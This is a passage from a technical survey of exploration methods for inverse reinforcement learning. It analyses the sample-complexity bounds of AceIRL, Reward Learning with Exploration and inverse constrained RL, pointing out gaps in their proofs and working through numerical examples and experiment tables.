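Another result suggests that this bound is too low to be correct. According to one lemma in the proof, E bounds the error caused by P̂ for all policies and all rewards. If so, once AceIRL Greedy had stopped, the learner could plan with P̂ for any reward and lose at most ε/2. This is the task of reward-free exploration, for which Jin and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. For large enough S, that is more than H⁴SA/ε², regardless of constants and logarithmic factors.

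As with the simulator baseline, the cause is that Hoeffding's inequality holds for a V fixed in advance, but the feasible rewards include those for which the data happen to give the worst estimates.

Suppose that an action at the first of 10 steps leads to each of 5,000 states with equal probability, and that the agent then stays there. After 40,000 tries, the learner has seen each state eight times on average. A reward of 1 per step in every state seen fewer than eight times, and 0 in the others, gives the rarely seen states a value of 9. P̂ assigns these states about 0.14 too little probability in total, so it underestimates the expected value by about 0.14 × 9 = 1.26. This exceeds the width, which is only 0.89 with 4 actions and δ = 0.05. If half the states had been chosen before sampling and given a value of 9, the error would typically have been about 0.02.

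One of two common fixes is to cover all possible V with a fine grid and require the bound to hold for every function on the grid. If each of 20 states can take 100 different values, there are 10⁴⁰ functions. The allowed failure probability for each function must then be 10⁴⁰ times smaller, which adds log(10⁴⁰), or about 92, to ℓ. With 1,000 states, it adds about 4,600. The number of visits needed is proportional to ℓ, so it gains a factor that grows roughly linearly with S.

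The other way, which Kaufmann and colleagues take, is to bound the total error in all the next-state probabilities at once, since this covers every V. In place of ℓ they use

β = log(2SAH/δ) + (S−1)·log(e(1 + n/(S−1))).

The recursion and the stopping rule stay the same. In the 20-state example, with β instead of ℓ in its formula, the width begins to shrink after about 810 visits instead of 190, and reaches a tenth of its maximum after about 161,000 instead of 26,600.

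Zhao and colleagues correct AceIRL's bound in this way. For rewards of at most 1 in size, they get

Õ(H⁴S²A/ε² + H²SA/(Δε)) episodes,

where Δ is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any of the actions it uses. The second term is the cost of noticing rare expert actions, which Lindner and colleagues leave out. It exceeds the first only if Δ is below ε/(H²S). With 20 states, 10 steps and ε = 1, that is an action the expert takes less than once in 2,000 visits.

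At first sight, the change from H⁵SA to H⁴S²A looks like an exchange of one factor of H for one of S. But the first counts transitions and the second counts episodes, so the power of H is the same and the extra S is the only real difference in the leading term:

| Leading term for R_max = 1 | Episodes | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| AceIRL Greedy, as Lindner and colleagues state it | H⁴SA/ε² | H⁵SA/ε² |
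| AceIRL, as Zhao and colleagues correct it | H⁴S²A/ε² | H⁵S²A/ε² |
| Even sampling with a simulator, one V fixed in advance | – | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Even sampling with a simulator, every V, from the bound of Metelli and colleagues | – | H⁵S²A/ε² |

The comparison with the simulator still holds after the correction, because the simulator's bound gains the same factor. However, the claim that either method can learn about all rewards with a number of samples proportional to S no longer holds.

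The proof has a gap even if the rewards to compare are fixed in advance. When it replaces P̂ with P, it applies Hoeffding's inequality to E, which the learner computes from the same data. This gap may be easier to close. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, UCB-VI finds a good policy for a single reward that the learner can observe, using a number of episodes proportional to SA when ε is small.

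The extra factor of S arises because P̂ must be accurate enough for planning with any reward, which AceIRL's own success criterion does not require. A learner with fewer rewards to consider can avoid most of this factor. Zhao and colleagues state their bounds for any chosen collection of V and A, and replace one factor of S with the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover the collection. For a list of 1,000 candidate rewards, that logarithm is at most about 7, however many states there are.

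## Choosing exploration by the uncertainty it will remove

AceIRL Greedy sends the learner where the total confidence width is largest. Lindner and colleagues point out that it targets current uncertainty instead of looking for the policy that will reduce uncertainty most, and that it uses episodes to measure policies its data already show to be bad. The full version of AceIRL predicts how much each exploration policy would shrink the widths and excludes policies that no longer look optimal.

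### Predicting the widths after a batch

Recomputing the exploration policy after every episode takes time, so the learner runs each policy for a batch of N_E episodes. If d_h(s,a) is the policy's visitation probability under the estimated transition model, the learner can expect to try action a in state s at step h another N_E·d_h(s,a) times. AceIRL adds this to the n tries so far and predicts a width of

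Ĉ_h(s,a) = (H−h)·R_max·min(1, 2√(2ℓ/(n + N_E·d_h(s,a)))).

Once a width has begun to shrink, it is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried. If an action has 100 tries and the batch adds 300, its width halves, because √(100/400) = 1/2. If the batch adds only 10, the width falls by about 5%.

Suppose that ℓ is 10 and a batch has 200 episodes. The learner has tried one path 100 times and another path of the same length 120 times, so their widths at the first step are 0.89 and 0.82 of the maximum. AceIRL Greedy sends all 200 episodes down the path with 100 tries, which leaves widths of 0.52 and 0.82. A learner that splits the batch 110 to 90 gets 210 tries and a width of 0.62 on each path. The split reduces the larger width by 31%, compared with 9% for AceIRL Greedy. Predicting how much uncertainty a batch will remove matters much less when each batch has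 one episode, because AceIRL Greedy would switch paths as soon as the other one became more uncertain.

### Leaving out policies that no longer look optimal

The error bound for AceIRL Greedy compares only the best policy for the true reward and the best policy for the estimated reward, so confidence widths along other policies don't affect it. The learner doesn't know either policy, so it keeps a set of policies that should contain both.

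After each batch, an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm picks one reward r̂ from the estimated feasible set. The learner then keeps every policy whose total reward, under r̂ and P̂, is within 10ε_k of the best, where ε_k is the largest total width along any previously kept policy. Initially ε_0 = H/10, so the first set contains every policy if rewards are at most 1. If the carrot is worth 5.5 under r̂ and the treasure path is worth 5, the learner continues to explore the treasure path until ε_k falls below 0.05.

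The number 10 comes from requiring that no policy the learner drops turns out to be optimal later. New estimates of the reward can change the total reward of the dropped policy and of the current best policy by up to 4ε_k each. Moving from P̂ to the true transitions can change each by up to another ε_k, which brings the sum to 10ε_k.

Lindner and colleagues' argument wrongly assumes that every true feasible reward lies within the confidence width of every estimated one. With perfect estimates the widths would be zero, but the feasible set would still contain many rewards, including the zero reward. The bound holds only for two rewards built from the same V and A, so the set of kept policies depends on which reward the algorithm picks. If it picks one under which the treasure is worthless, the learner soon drops the treasure path and stops measuring how often that path succeeds, although that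 probability determines how valuable the treasure could be. The final policy may be good in this environment, but the estimated feasible set will be inaccurate about the treasure.

### Turning the choice into a convex program

The learner now wants the exploration policy π that makes the largest predicted total width among the kept policies as small as possible:

min over π of max over kept π' of Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d'_h(s,a)·Ĉ_h(s,a),

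where d' is the visitation probability of π', and Ĉ depends on π through the tries that π will add. This looks hard, because the chance of reaching a state is a product of the probabilities of all the actions that lead there.

The unknowns are the visitation probabilities d_h(s,a). Non-negative values of d_h(s,a) correspond to some policy exactly when the probability of being in each state equals the probability of entering it from the previous step, and these conditions are linear equations. The policy is then π_h(a|s) = d_h(s,a)/Σ_{a'} d_h(s,a').

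With π fixed, the inner problem is a linear program. The total width is linear in d', and so is the condition that π' comes within 10ε_k of the best total reward, V*. Every linear program has a dual, a minimisation with the same optimal value. Here the dual looks for numbers y_h(s) and λ ≥ 0 that minimise

y_0(s₀) − λ·(V* − 10ε_k), subject to y_h(s) ≥ Ĉ_h(s,a) + λ·r̂_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P̂(s'|s,a) y_{h+1}(s') for every s, a and h, with y_H = 0.

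The constraint is the usual planning equation, with the width plus λ times the estimated reward in place of the reward. If λ is zero, y is the total width that AceIRL Greedy computes, apart from its caps. A larger λ gives more weight to policies that also earn reward. (The matrix form that Lindner and colleagues print leaves out V*. Without it, every policy satisfies the condition when rewards are non-negative.)

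Both problems are now minimisations, so the learner can solve them as one. The combined problem is convex because 1/√(n + N_E·d) is convex in d: each extra visit reduces this term less than the one before. The program omits the cap min(1, …) because it would break the convexity. In an environment with 41 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the learner must choose 3,280 visitation probabilities in every round.

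### The bound and its missing gap

The main theorem gives the number of samples as

Õ( min{ H⁵R_max²SA/ε², H⁴R_max²SA·ε_{τ−1}²/(g²ε²) } ),

where τ is the round in which the algorithm stops. The gap g is the smallest absolute advantage |Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s)| of any action, under the optimal policy for the true feasible reward closest to r̂. The H⁵ expression is the bound for AceIRL Greedy, and the proof omits the same factor of S. The expression with g is supposed to show what the new exploration strategy gains.

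Its proof uses Kakade and Langford's lemma that a policy's total loss is the sum of the losses of its individual actions, weighted by how often it takes them. If every width is at most 1% of the loss from taking that action, the total width along a policy is at most 1% of that policy's loss. The kept policies lose at most about 12ε_{τ−1}, so their total widths are of order ε if each width is a fraction of order ε/ε_{τ−1} of the action's loss. Clearly bad actions need few visits because their intervals can be wide.

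The ratio ε_{τ−1}/ε depends on the batch size. The algorithm stops when the error bound falls to ε/4, so with small batches the bound in the previous round is only slightly above ε/4. The ratio is then about a quarter, and ε cancels out of the expression, leaving H⁴R_max²SA/g². If the learner has tried an action 1,000 times and the last batch adds 50 tries, the width shrinks by about 2%. If the batch adds 3,000, the width halves, so ε_{τ−1} is about twice as large as it would be with small batches and the expression is about four times larger.

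All this assumes that g is positive, but g is always zero. The minimum is over all states, actions and steps, and the proof in the appendix does not exclude optimal actions. Every state has an optimal action at every step, and its advantage is zero. The expression with g is therefore infinite, and the theorem reduces to the H⁵ bound. Excluding optimal actions from the minimum would not fix the proof. An optimal policy has zero loss, but the widths along its route have a positive sum, so no multiple of the loss can bound that sum. A correct version would need a separate term in 1/ε² for the actions on optimal routes, and a large gap would reduce the samples needed only for the other actions.

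### Experiments

The evidence for the full algorithm therefore comes from simulations. Lindner and colleagues tested each method with a simulated expert that always takes the same action in a given state. They measured normalised regret, the loss of the learned policy divided by the gap between the best and worst possible policies, and counted the samples each method needed to bring it below 0.4. They estimated the reward r̂ with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method. The results below are means over 50 random seeds, with standard errors.

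In Four Paths, the learner starts where four chains of ten states meet, and one randomly chosen chain ends in a reward of 1. Each direction has its own probability, between 0 and 0.3, of moving the learner the wrong way. Double Chain is a line of 31 states, where the learner starts in the middle and the reward is at the right end. Episodes last 20 steps in both, and 10 steps in the smaller environments.

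| Environment | N_E | Simulator, even sampling | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 1,900 ± 71 | 17,840 ± 1,886 | 24,180 ± 1,747 | 10,780 ± 1,369 |
| Four Paths | 100 | same | same | 32,760 ± 2,172 | 14,080 ± 1,603 |
| Four Paths | 200 | same | same | 52,000 ± 4,057 | 16,160 ± 2,033 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 1,980 ± 66 | 23,640 ± 2,195 | 16,240 ± 842 | 11,580 ± 870 |
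| Double Chain | 100 | same | same | 22,200 ± 1,329 | 15,440 ± 1,031 |
| Double Chain | 200 | same | same | 37,200 ± 1,664 | 20,400 ± 1,629 |
| Random MDPs | 1 | 22 ± 1 | 22 ± 1 | 23 ± 1 | 21 ± 1 |
| Chain | 1 | 78 ± 2 | 161 ± 8 | 153 ± 8 | 142 ± 9 |
| Gridworld | 1 | 43 ± 2 | 45 ± 2 | 46 ± 3 | 48 ± 2 |

With batches of 50 episodes, the full algorithm needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration in Four Paths and about half as many in Double Chain. In Four Paths that is about 540 episodes, or 11 batches. The advantage shrinks as the batches grow, and with 200 episodes per batch the two methods are within one standard error of each other in Four Paths. Learning with a simulator takes about one-sixth as many samples as the full algorithm, although the bounds for the two grow at the same rate.

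AceIRL Greedy did worse than random exploration in Four Paths at every batch size. Lindner and colleagues say it is sensitive to N_E because it doesn't take the batch size into account. The caps on the widths may also have hurt AceIRL Greedy. In a 20-step problem, they can keep all first moves tied for tens of thousands of tries, but AceIRL Greedy finished within about 1,200 episodes at N_E = 50. Its choice among the four paths may therefore have depended on how the code breaks ties. The convex program has no caps, so it can distinguish 10 tries from 100.

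The same arithmetic suggests the set of kept policies played no part in these results. No policy can lose more than 20 in an episode of 20 steps with rewards up to 1, so the learner cannot drop any policy until ε_k is below 2. After 540 episodes, it has tried each action at each step at most 540 times. Even if it had tried every action on a route that often, the widths along the route would add up to more than 80. Unless the code uses smaller constants than the paper, the full algorithm kept every policy throughout, so its whole advantage came from predicting the widths and removing the caps.

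Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. Lindner and colleagues built Ace-RF, a variant for learners with no expert. It predicts the widths in the same way but has no expert data to rule out policies. In Double Chain, it did significantly better than Reward-free UCRL when the batches were large.

The small environments hardly test exploration. In the random MDPs, any action can lead to any of the nine states, and two episodes were enough for every method. In Chain, an action can move the learner off the chain to a state where even the best action has only a 0.05 probability of returning it at each step. A learner that leaves the chain usually wastes the rest of its episode, while one with a simulator can sample another state directly. This is probably why learning with a simulator took half as many samples.

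The method needs a table with an entry for every state, action and step, and it solves a convex program in every round. The largest environment had 41 states, and all the experiments together took less than 48 hours on a 128-core server. Lindner and colleagues suggest two next steps, extending the method to continuous states and finding an algorithm that doesn't need the convex program.

### Inferring constraints instead of rewards

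Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes the goal is known and infers the constraints from an expert's behaviour. For example, the designers of a delivery robot know that it should arrive quickly, but may not be able to list every shortcut that a human courier would consider unsafe. Most earlier methods needed a simulator. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2025) adapts AceIRL's confidence widths and its set of plausible policies to this problem, but not its prediction of future widths.

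In this model, each action has a known reward and an unknown cost between 0 and C_max. The expert maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget b. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1, so 1/(1−γ) replaces the fixed episode length H.

If a policy would earn more than the expert's, it must exceed the cost budget, since otherwise the expert would have used it. If it would earn less, the expert had reason to avoid it anyway, so its cost remains unknown. Suppose the learner knows that the carrot is worth 4 and the treasure 10, that the treasure path succeeds half the time, and that the expert takes the carrot. The treasure path is worth 5, so it must violate a constraint. If the learner underestimates the success probability as 0.3, the path seems to be worth only 3, less than the carrot, and the learner has no evidence of a constraint.

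The costs that explain the expert have a formula much like the one for feasible rewards:

c(s,a) = ζ(s,a)·A^r(s,a) + V^c(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V^c(s').

V^c(s) is the expert's expected cost from state s onwards. A^r(s,a) is the extra reward from taking action a once instead of following the expert, and ζ is any positive number. An action that would earn more than the expert's must therefore also cost more. The 2024 version of the paper proves this for a budget of zero, and for larger budgets when the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

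The transition model now matters twice, because the learner needs it to compute A^r as well as the expected future cost. This makes the confidence width σ√(ℓ/(2n)), capped at C_max, with

σ = γC_max·(R_max(3+γ)/g_r + 1 − γ)/(1−γ)²,

where g_r is the smallest non-zero value of |A^r|. With γ = 0.9, ℓ = 10 and rewards and costs up to 1, the width starts to shrink after about 650,000 visits if g_r is 1, and after about 62 million if it is 0.1. The learner can't compute g_r exactly either, since it depends on the true transition model.

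The simpler of the two algorithms, BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction), plans with the width as its reward, as AceIRL Greedy does. Its sample complexity bound is Õ(σ²SA/((1−γ)²ε²)), apart from a change to σ that matters only when σ is very small. This equals the paper's bound for uniform sampling with a simulator.

That bound is too low for a learner that has to reach states by acting in the environment. BEAR stops when the largest width at any state and action is small enough, so a state that no policy reaches often can keep it running for a very long time. The bound doesn't account for those episodes, because the proof adds up the visits that each state and action needs and assumes the learner makes no extra ones. AceIRL avoids this problem by weighting each width by the probability of reaching that state and action.

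PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) also maximises the total width, but only over policies whose estimated cost is close enough to the lowest possible and whose estimated reward is high enough compared with that of the estimated optimal policy. The reward condition makes sense because the policies that could earn more reward than the expert are the ones that reveal constraints. As printed, the condition requires a policy to beat the estimated optimal policy by the margin of error. This would exclude the estimated optimal policy itself, so the margin presumably has the wrong sign. PCSE solves this problem over visitation probabilities too, using gradient steps that alternate between the policy and the weights on the two conditions.

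The bound for PCSE is the smaller of BEAR's and

Õ( σ²(6ε_{K−1} + b)²SA/(g_c²ε_K²) ),

where K is the last round and g_c is the smallest cost advantage over all states and actions. It has the same defect as the bound for the full AceIRL, because the action with the lowest expected cost has an advantage of zero. Even with a positive g_c, a positive budget b would keep the number of samples growing as 1/ε², however small the batches.

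Yue and colleagues compared both algorithms with random exploration, ε-greedy exploration (which acts at random a small fraction of the time), maximum-entropy exploration and an optimism bonus. They used four gridworlds in which the environment replaced the chosen action with a random one 5% of the time. All six methods eventually reached similar rewards and costs, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. They also used PCSE to infer constraints in Point Maze, where an agent with continuous states and noisy observations has to reach a ball inside a maze.

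In two of the gridworlds, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones. The method looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behavior, so it leaves out forbidden cells that the expert had no reason to enter. If the target moved, the shortest route might cross one of those cells, and an agent relying on the inferred constraints would take it. Yue and colleagues leave the transfer of constraints to new environments for future work.

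## Exploring without a reward and fitting the reward set afterwards

AceIRL Greedy does not use the expert's actions to decide where to go, so a learner could just as well explore first and consult the expert afterwards. Zhao and colleagues designed Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE) this way, building on methods for reward-free exploration.

### Reaching every state that matters

In reward-free exploration, which Jin and colleagues introduced, the learner first collects episodes without any reward. After the interaction ends, it receives a series of reward functions, which may be chosen based on the data. For each one, the learner must compute a policy within ε of optimal using only the data it has already collected.

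Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a step if some policy reaches it there with probability at least q, and the learner can ignore the rest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most H in reward when it reaches an ignored state. There are SH combinations of state and step, so ignoring the insignificant ones loses at most SH²q in expected reward. Setting q = ε/(2SH²) keeps this loss below ε/2. With 10 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the learner can ignore a state at any step where every policy reaches it less than once in 20,000 episodes on average.

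To cover the other states, the learner makes up a reward for each state s and step h, equal to 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. The expected total of this reward is the probability of reaching s at step h, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises it learns how to get there. The learner keeps every policy the algorithm tried and changes each one to act at random once it reaches s at step h. After doing this for every state and step, the learner collects its actual data by running policies picked at random from the collection.

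For every significant state s, the policies trained to reach s at step h get there, on average, at least half as often as the best policy could. The learner uses one of these policies in 1/(SH) of episodes, and on arrival takes any given action 1/A of the time, so the data contain each action in s at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could produce it. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this fraction is 1/400. If the best route to the treasure succeeds half the time, the learner tries each action there at least once every 800 episodes on average.

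The algorithm that learns the routes must handle states that are significant but rare. Jin and colleagues use EULER, by Zanette and Brunskill, because its error shrinks with the largest possible expected total reward, which here is the probability λ of reaching the state. EULER therefore needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/λ, rather than the 1/λ² needed under the usual error bound. For a state that the learner can reach once in 20,000 episodes, this reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 20,000.

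### Why the data serve any reward

The learner estimates the transition model from these data and, when a reward arrives, plans with the estimate P̂. Jin and colleagues prove that after about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, the expected total reward of any policy under P̂ is within ε of its true value, for all reward functions simultaneously. As in the argument behind AceIRL's stopping rule, using P̂ instead of P adds at most ε of error to the value of the optimal policy and at most ε to the value of the planned policy. If the planning method is accurate to ε, the total loss is therefore at most 3ε.

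The guarantee covers every reward because the learner collected its data without using any reward. Errors in P̂ matter mainly in states that a policy visits often, and the data contain many visits to those states.

Including the episodes spent on learning the routes, the whole procedure costs

Õ(H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε) episodes.

Learning the routes costs less than collecting the data only if ε is below 1/(S²H²), which is 1/10,000 with 10 states and 10 steps.

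The factor S² is unavoidable, because Jin and colleagues proved a lower bound of H²S²A/ε² that holds even if the transition model is the same at every step. For a single reward known in advance, about H²SA/ε² is enough. Their hard example contains a state whose actions lead to many next states with almost equal probabilities. A reward placed on the right next states can expose any error in the estimated distribution, so the learner has to know the whole distribution, which takes about SA/ε² tries. A tree of known moves leads to about S such states, and a reward can send the agent to any one of them, which adds the other factor of S. The factor of H² arises because the agent stays wherever it lands and collects the reward there at every remaining step, so a bad choice can lose up to H times as much reward.

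Later methods reduced the dependence on H. AceIRL Greedy is modelled on the adaptive algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues, which has no separate stage for learning routes and takes Õ(H⁴S²A/ε²) episodes. Ménard and co-authors (2021) lowered this to Õ(H³S²A/ε²) in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*.

### The steps of Reward Learning with Exploration

**Finding a mixture of policies.** RLE needs data that cover whatever any policy might do, and takes its exploration routine from Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Working forward from the first step, the routine picks a mixture of policies that covers the current step well, plays it for M episodes, and uses the transitions to estimate which states each policy would reach at the next step. At the end it picks one mixture for the whole episode,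 the one that maximises

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} log( 1/(KH) + d_h(s,a) ),

where d_h(s,a) is the mixture's estimated visitation probability and K is the number of episodes the learner will collect with it.

Because of the logarithm, doubling a small probability increases the objective as much as doubling a large one. Suppose the treasure path succeeds one time in a hundred and the learner takes it with probability x. At the second step, the learner is at the carrot with probability 1−x, at the treasure with probability 0.01x and at the dead end with probability 0.99x. Ignoring the small 1/(KH), the sum of the logarithms is log(1−x) + 2·log x plus a constant, and it is largest at x = 2/3. The success probability only affects the constant, so the learner would take the path just as often if it succeeded half the time.

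An agent that always takes the treasure path is 1.5 times as likely as this mixture to reach the treasure, and 1.5 times as likely to reach the dead end. An agent that always takes the carrot path is three times as likely as the mixture to reach the carrot. For either agent, the ratios add up to 3, the number of reachable places. This is an instance of a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz. Over a whole episode, the ratios add up to at most SAH for every policy, and the routine stops searching once the sum is guaranteed to be at most 2SAH.

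The learner plays the mixture for K episodes, and the expert gives feedback at every step. RLE does not involve the expert before this point, so the same exploration could serve several experts.

The learner subsamples its data, keeping at most a preset number of transitions for each state, action and step. This limit is roughly a quarter of the expected number. The number of visits at the second step depends on what happened at the first, because an episode reaches the treasure only if the path succeeded. Because the limits are fixed in advance, the transitions it keeps can be treated as independent samples in the proof. Zhao and colleagues say they subsample for theoretical simplicity.

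**Fitting the rewards.** The learner estimates P̂ and notes which actions it has seen the expert use. For each choice of V and A in the formula for feasible rewards, it returns

r̂_h(s,a) = −A_h(s,a)·1{expert not seen taking a} + V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} P̂_h(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s') − b_h(s,a).

The penalty b is, up to constants, logarithms and smaller terms, √(log 𝒩 · Var/n). Here n is the number of transitions kept, Var is the variance of the next state's value under P̂, and 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to cover all the V considered. If the treasure is worth 10 and the learner estimates that the path succeeds with probability 0.4, the variance is 24, so √(24/n) is about 0.5 after 100 tries and 0.05 after 10,000. If both outcomes were worth 10, the variance would be zero and only the smaller terms would remain. Each V therefore has its own penalty, whereas AceIRL uses the same width for every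 V.

With high probability, the learned reward never exceeds the true one, because the penalty is at least as large as the error from P̂. This protects an agent that plans with the learned reward. If the learner has missed one of the expert's actions, it subtracts an A that the true formula does not, which also lowers the learned reward.

The penalty takes its maximum value, of order H, for an action the learner never tried. This is harmless in the environment where the learner explored, because no policy is likely to reach the states where such actions remain. But if somebody repairs a path to the treasure that almost never worked, an agent with this reward may still avoid the treasure, because the learner had no data about what lies there.

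### The guarantee and the lower bound

Theorem 5.1 of Zhao and colleagues covers small enough ε. It states that with probability at least 1−δ, the learned reward never exceeds the true one and the two reward mappings are within ε of each other along every policy, after

Õ(H⁴SA·log 𝒩/ε² + H²SA/(Δε)) episodes,

where Δ is again the probability of the expert's rarest action. For the whole feasible set, log 𝒩 is at most of order S, so the leading term is H⁴S²A/ε².

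The mixture's coverage explains the leading term. Along a policy π, the error is roughly the sum of the penalties weighted by d^π, its visitation probabilities. Write d^mix for those of the mixture. After K episodes a penalty is at most of order H·√(log 𝒩/(K·d^mix)), so the error is of order

H·√(log 𝒩/K) · Σ d^π/√(d^mix) ≤ H·√(log 𝒩/K) · √(Σ d^π) · √(Σ d^π/d^mix).

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The sum under the first root is H, because the policy makes one visit at each of the H steps, and the sum under the second is at most of order SAH. The error is therefore about H²·√(SA·log 𝒩/K), which falls to ε when K reaches H⁴SA·log 𝒩/ε².

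Zhao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs on the order of H³SA·min(S,A)/ε² episodes to learn the whole set in the worst case, even when the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If there are at least as many actions as states, this lower bound matches RLE's upper bound apart from one factor of H and logarithms. The gap is larger when there are more states than actions, as in most environments. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the upper bound is larger by a factor of 250H, ignoring logarithms. Zhao and colleagues attribute the min(S,A) to technicalities of their hard example and leave open whether it could become S.

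### Two kinds of expert feedback

In the first kind of feedback, the expert shows which action it would take in the learner's current state. If the expert varies its choice, the learner sees one of those choices at random. In the second kind, the learner takes an action and the expert says whether it would ever take that action.

Only the first kind of feedback requires a minimum probability Δ for the expert's actions, a condition Zhao and colleagues call well-posedness. If the expert takes an action with probability Δ, the chance that n visits all miss it is (1−Δ)^n. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the proof allows a miss probability of about 0.00006 for each combination, so for an action with Δ = 0.01 the learner needs about 960 visits to meet that limit. With the second kind of feedback, the learner only has to try the action once, so the Δ term disappears from the bound.

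RLE as written asks for feedback at every step of every episode it collects. At ε = 0.1 in this example, the leading term is 200 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, which means two billion questions. But the learned reward depends on the expert only through the list of actions the expert uses, so the learner could stop asking in a state once it has enough answers. That would take about 96,000 questions of the first kind (960 for each of 100 combinations of state and step) or 200 of the second.

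### How small ε has to be

Theorem 5.1 holds only for ε ≤ H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is too small for any experiment that could be run. With H = 10, S = 10 and A = 2, ε must be at most about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the leading term of the bound at that accuracy is about 10⁴⁰ episodes.

The condition comes from the cost of finding the mixture. The routine plays M episodes for each of H steps, and its analysis requires M to be at least about √(H⁹S⁷A⁷K). To keep these MH episodes from outnumbering the K episodes of data, K must be at least H¹¹S⁷A⁷. Inserting K = H⁴SA·log 𝒩/ε² gives

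ε² ≤ H⁻⁷(SA)⁻⁶·log 𝒩.

This restricts ε², while the theorem restricts ε itself in a similar way, so the printed condition seems much stricter than necessary for the argument. With log 𝒩 left out, the weaker condition allows ε up to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the example, which is still far too small to be useful.

Accepting a larger error doesn't help much either, because Li and colleagues also require M to be at most KH. The two requirements on M imply that MH is at least H⁹S⁷A⁷, or about 10¹⁸ episodes in the example, whatever the value of ε. The routine also discards its transition estimate for an action unless the number of times it has tried the action exceeds the product of H³S³A³, a logarithm and a constant. H³S³A³ alone is 8 million in the example.

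### A cheaper way to find the mixture

Much of this data requirement comes from starting afresh at every step. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, instead use a single run that can reuse its data throughout. In each episode, every combination of state, action and step earns an invented reward of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of visits so far and c is a constant. An online learning algorithm, which adjusts its policy gradually as the rewards change, picks the next policy. The final mixture is the average of all the policies it played. The invented reward approximates the slope of the logarithm, so the procedure roughly maximises the same kind of sum as Li and colleagues' routine.

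Finding the mixture this way takes Õ(H⁴S²A/ε) episodes. The table compares how many episodes the methods above need for reward-free exploration. The last column uses H = S = 10, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 2 × 10¹² |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Ménard and co-authors | H³S²A/ε² | 2 × 10⁷ |
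| Li and colleagues | H³S²A/ε², but at least H⁹S⁷A⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| Ridel and Cohen | H³S²A/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 4 × 10⁷ |

Ridel and Cohen's bound has a factor of log³(SAH/(δε)) in both terms, which is about 1,200 in the example with δ = 0.05. They note that the bound of Ménard and co-authors is still tighter for the reward-free problem. They also prove that when transitions can change from step to step, every method needs on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes, a rate that Lazzati and colleagues had also reached in 2024. Their proof uses a hard example in which the agent can wait at the start for as long as it likes and the transitions depend on when it leaves, so the learner has to study each difficult state separately for each possible time.

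Ridel and Cohen's mixture appears to have the properties that RLE needs, although they do not discuss inverse reinforcement learning. Their coverage theorem sets a threshold of about ε/(SAH²), up to logarithms. For every policy, the ratios over all combinations that the mixture visits with probability above this threshold again add up to at most order SAH, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument still works. The remaining combinations together receive at most about ε/H expected visits from any policy. The learned reward is off by at most order H per visit, so they add at most about ε to the error. The learner must also see the expert's rarer actions. In K episodes, the mixture visits each well-covered combination at least Kε/(SAH²) times, which reaches 1/Δ when K is H²SA/(Δε), a term already in Theorem 5.1.

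If this holds up, RLE with the new mixture would need

Õ(H⁴SA·log 𝒩/ε² + H²SA/(Δε) + H⁴S²A/ε) episodes.

For the whole feasible set, log 𝒩 is of order S, and finding the mixture would take fewer episodes than collecting the data for any ε below about 1. At ε = 0.1 in the example, it would add 20 million episodes to the 200 million needed for the data, ignoring constants and logarithms. A complete proof would have to replace the subsampling step, because RLE's preset numbers come from estimates that the old routine makes along the way. Ridel and Cohen split the data in two and use one half to decide how many transitions to keep from the other, which would probably work here too.

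An adaptive explorer might be another way to avoid the condition on ε. Zhao and colleagues give the corrected AceIRL the same bound as RLE without requiring ε to be tiny, but only for the weaker criterion of Lindner and colleagues. The corrected confidence widths hold for every V, so they bound the reward error wherever the learner goes, which is most of what the stronger criterion requires. However, the learner sums these widths under P̂, while the criterion uses the true transitions, and a proof would have to bound the difference without adding another factor of H.

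## Testing single rewards instead of recovering the whole set

RLE gives the learner a reward for any choice of V and A, but the learner must first find out which actions the expert uses in every state that matters. It can do this by watching the expert when there are a few hundred states, but not when there are millions, even if the environment has a simple structure.

### One unseen state can change the whole set

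The standard structure for large problems is the linear MDP. A known list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s,a), describes each action in each state, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in it:

r_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ_h and P_h(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ_h(s').

The learner does not know θ_h or μ_h. Two actions with the same features have the same reward and the same next-state probabilities, so by trying one the learner also learns about the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms use this to achieve bounds that depend on d and not on S.

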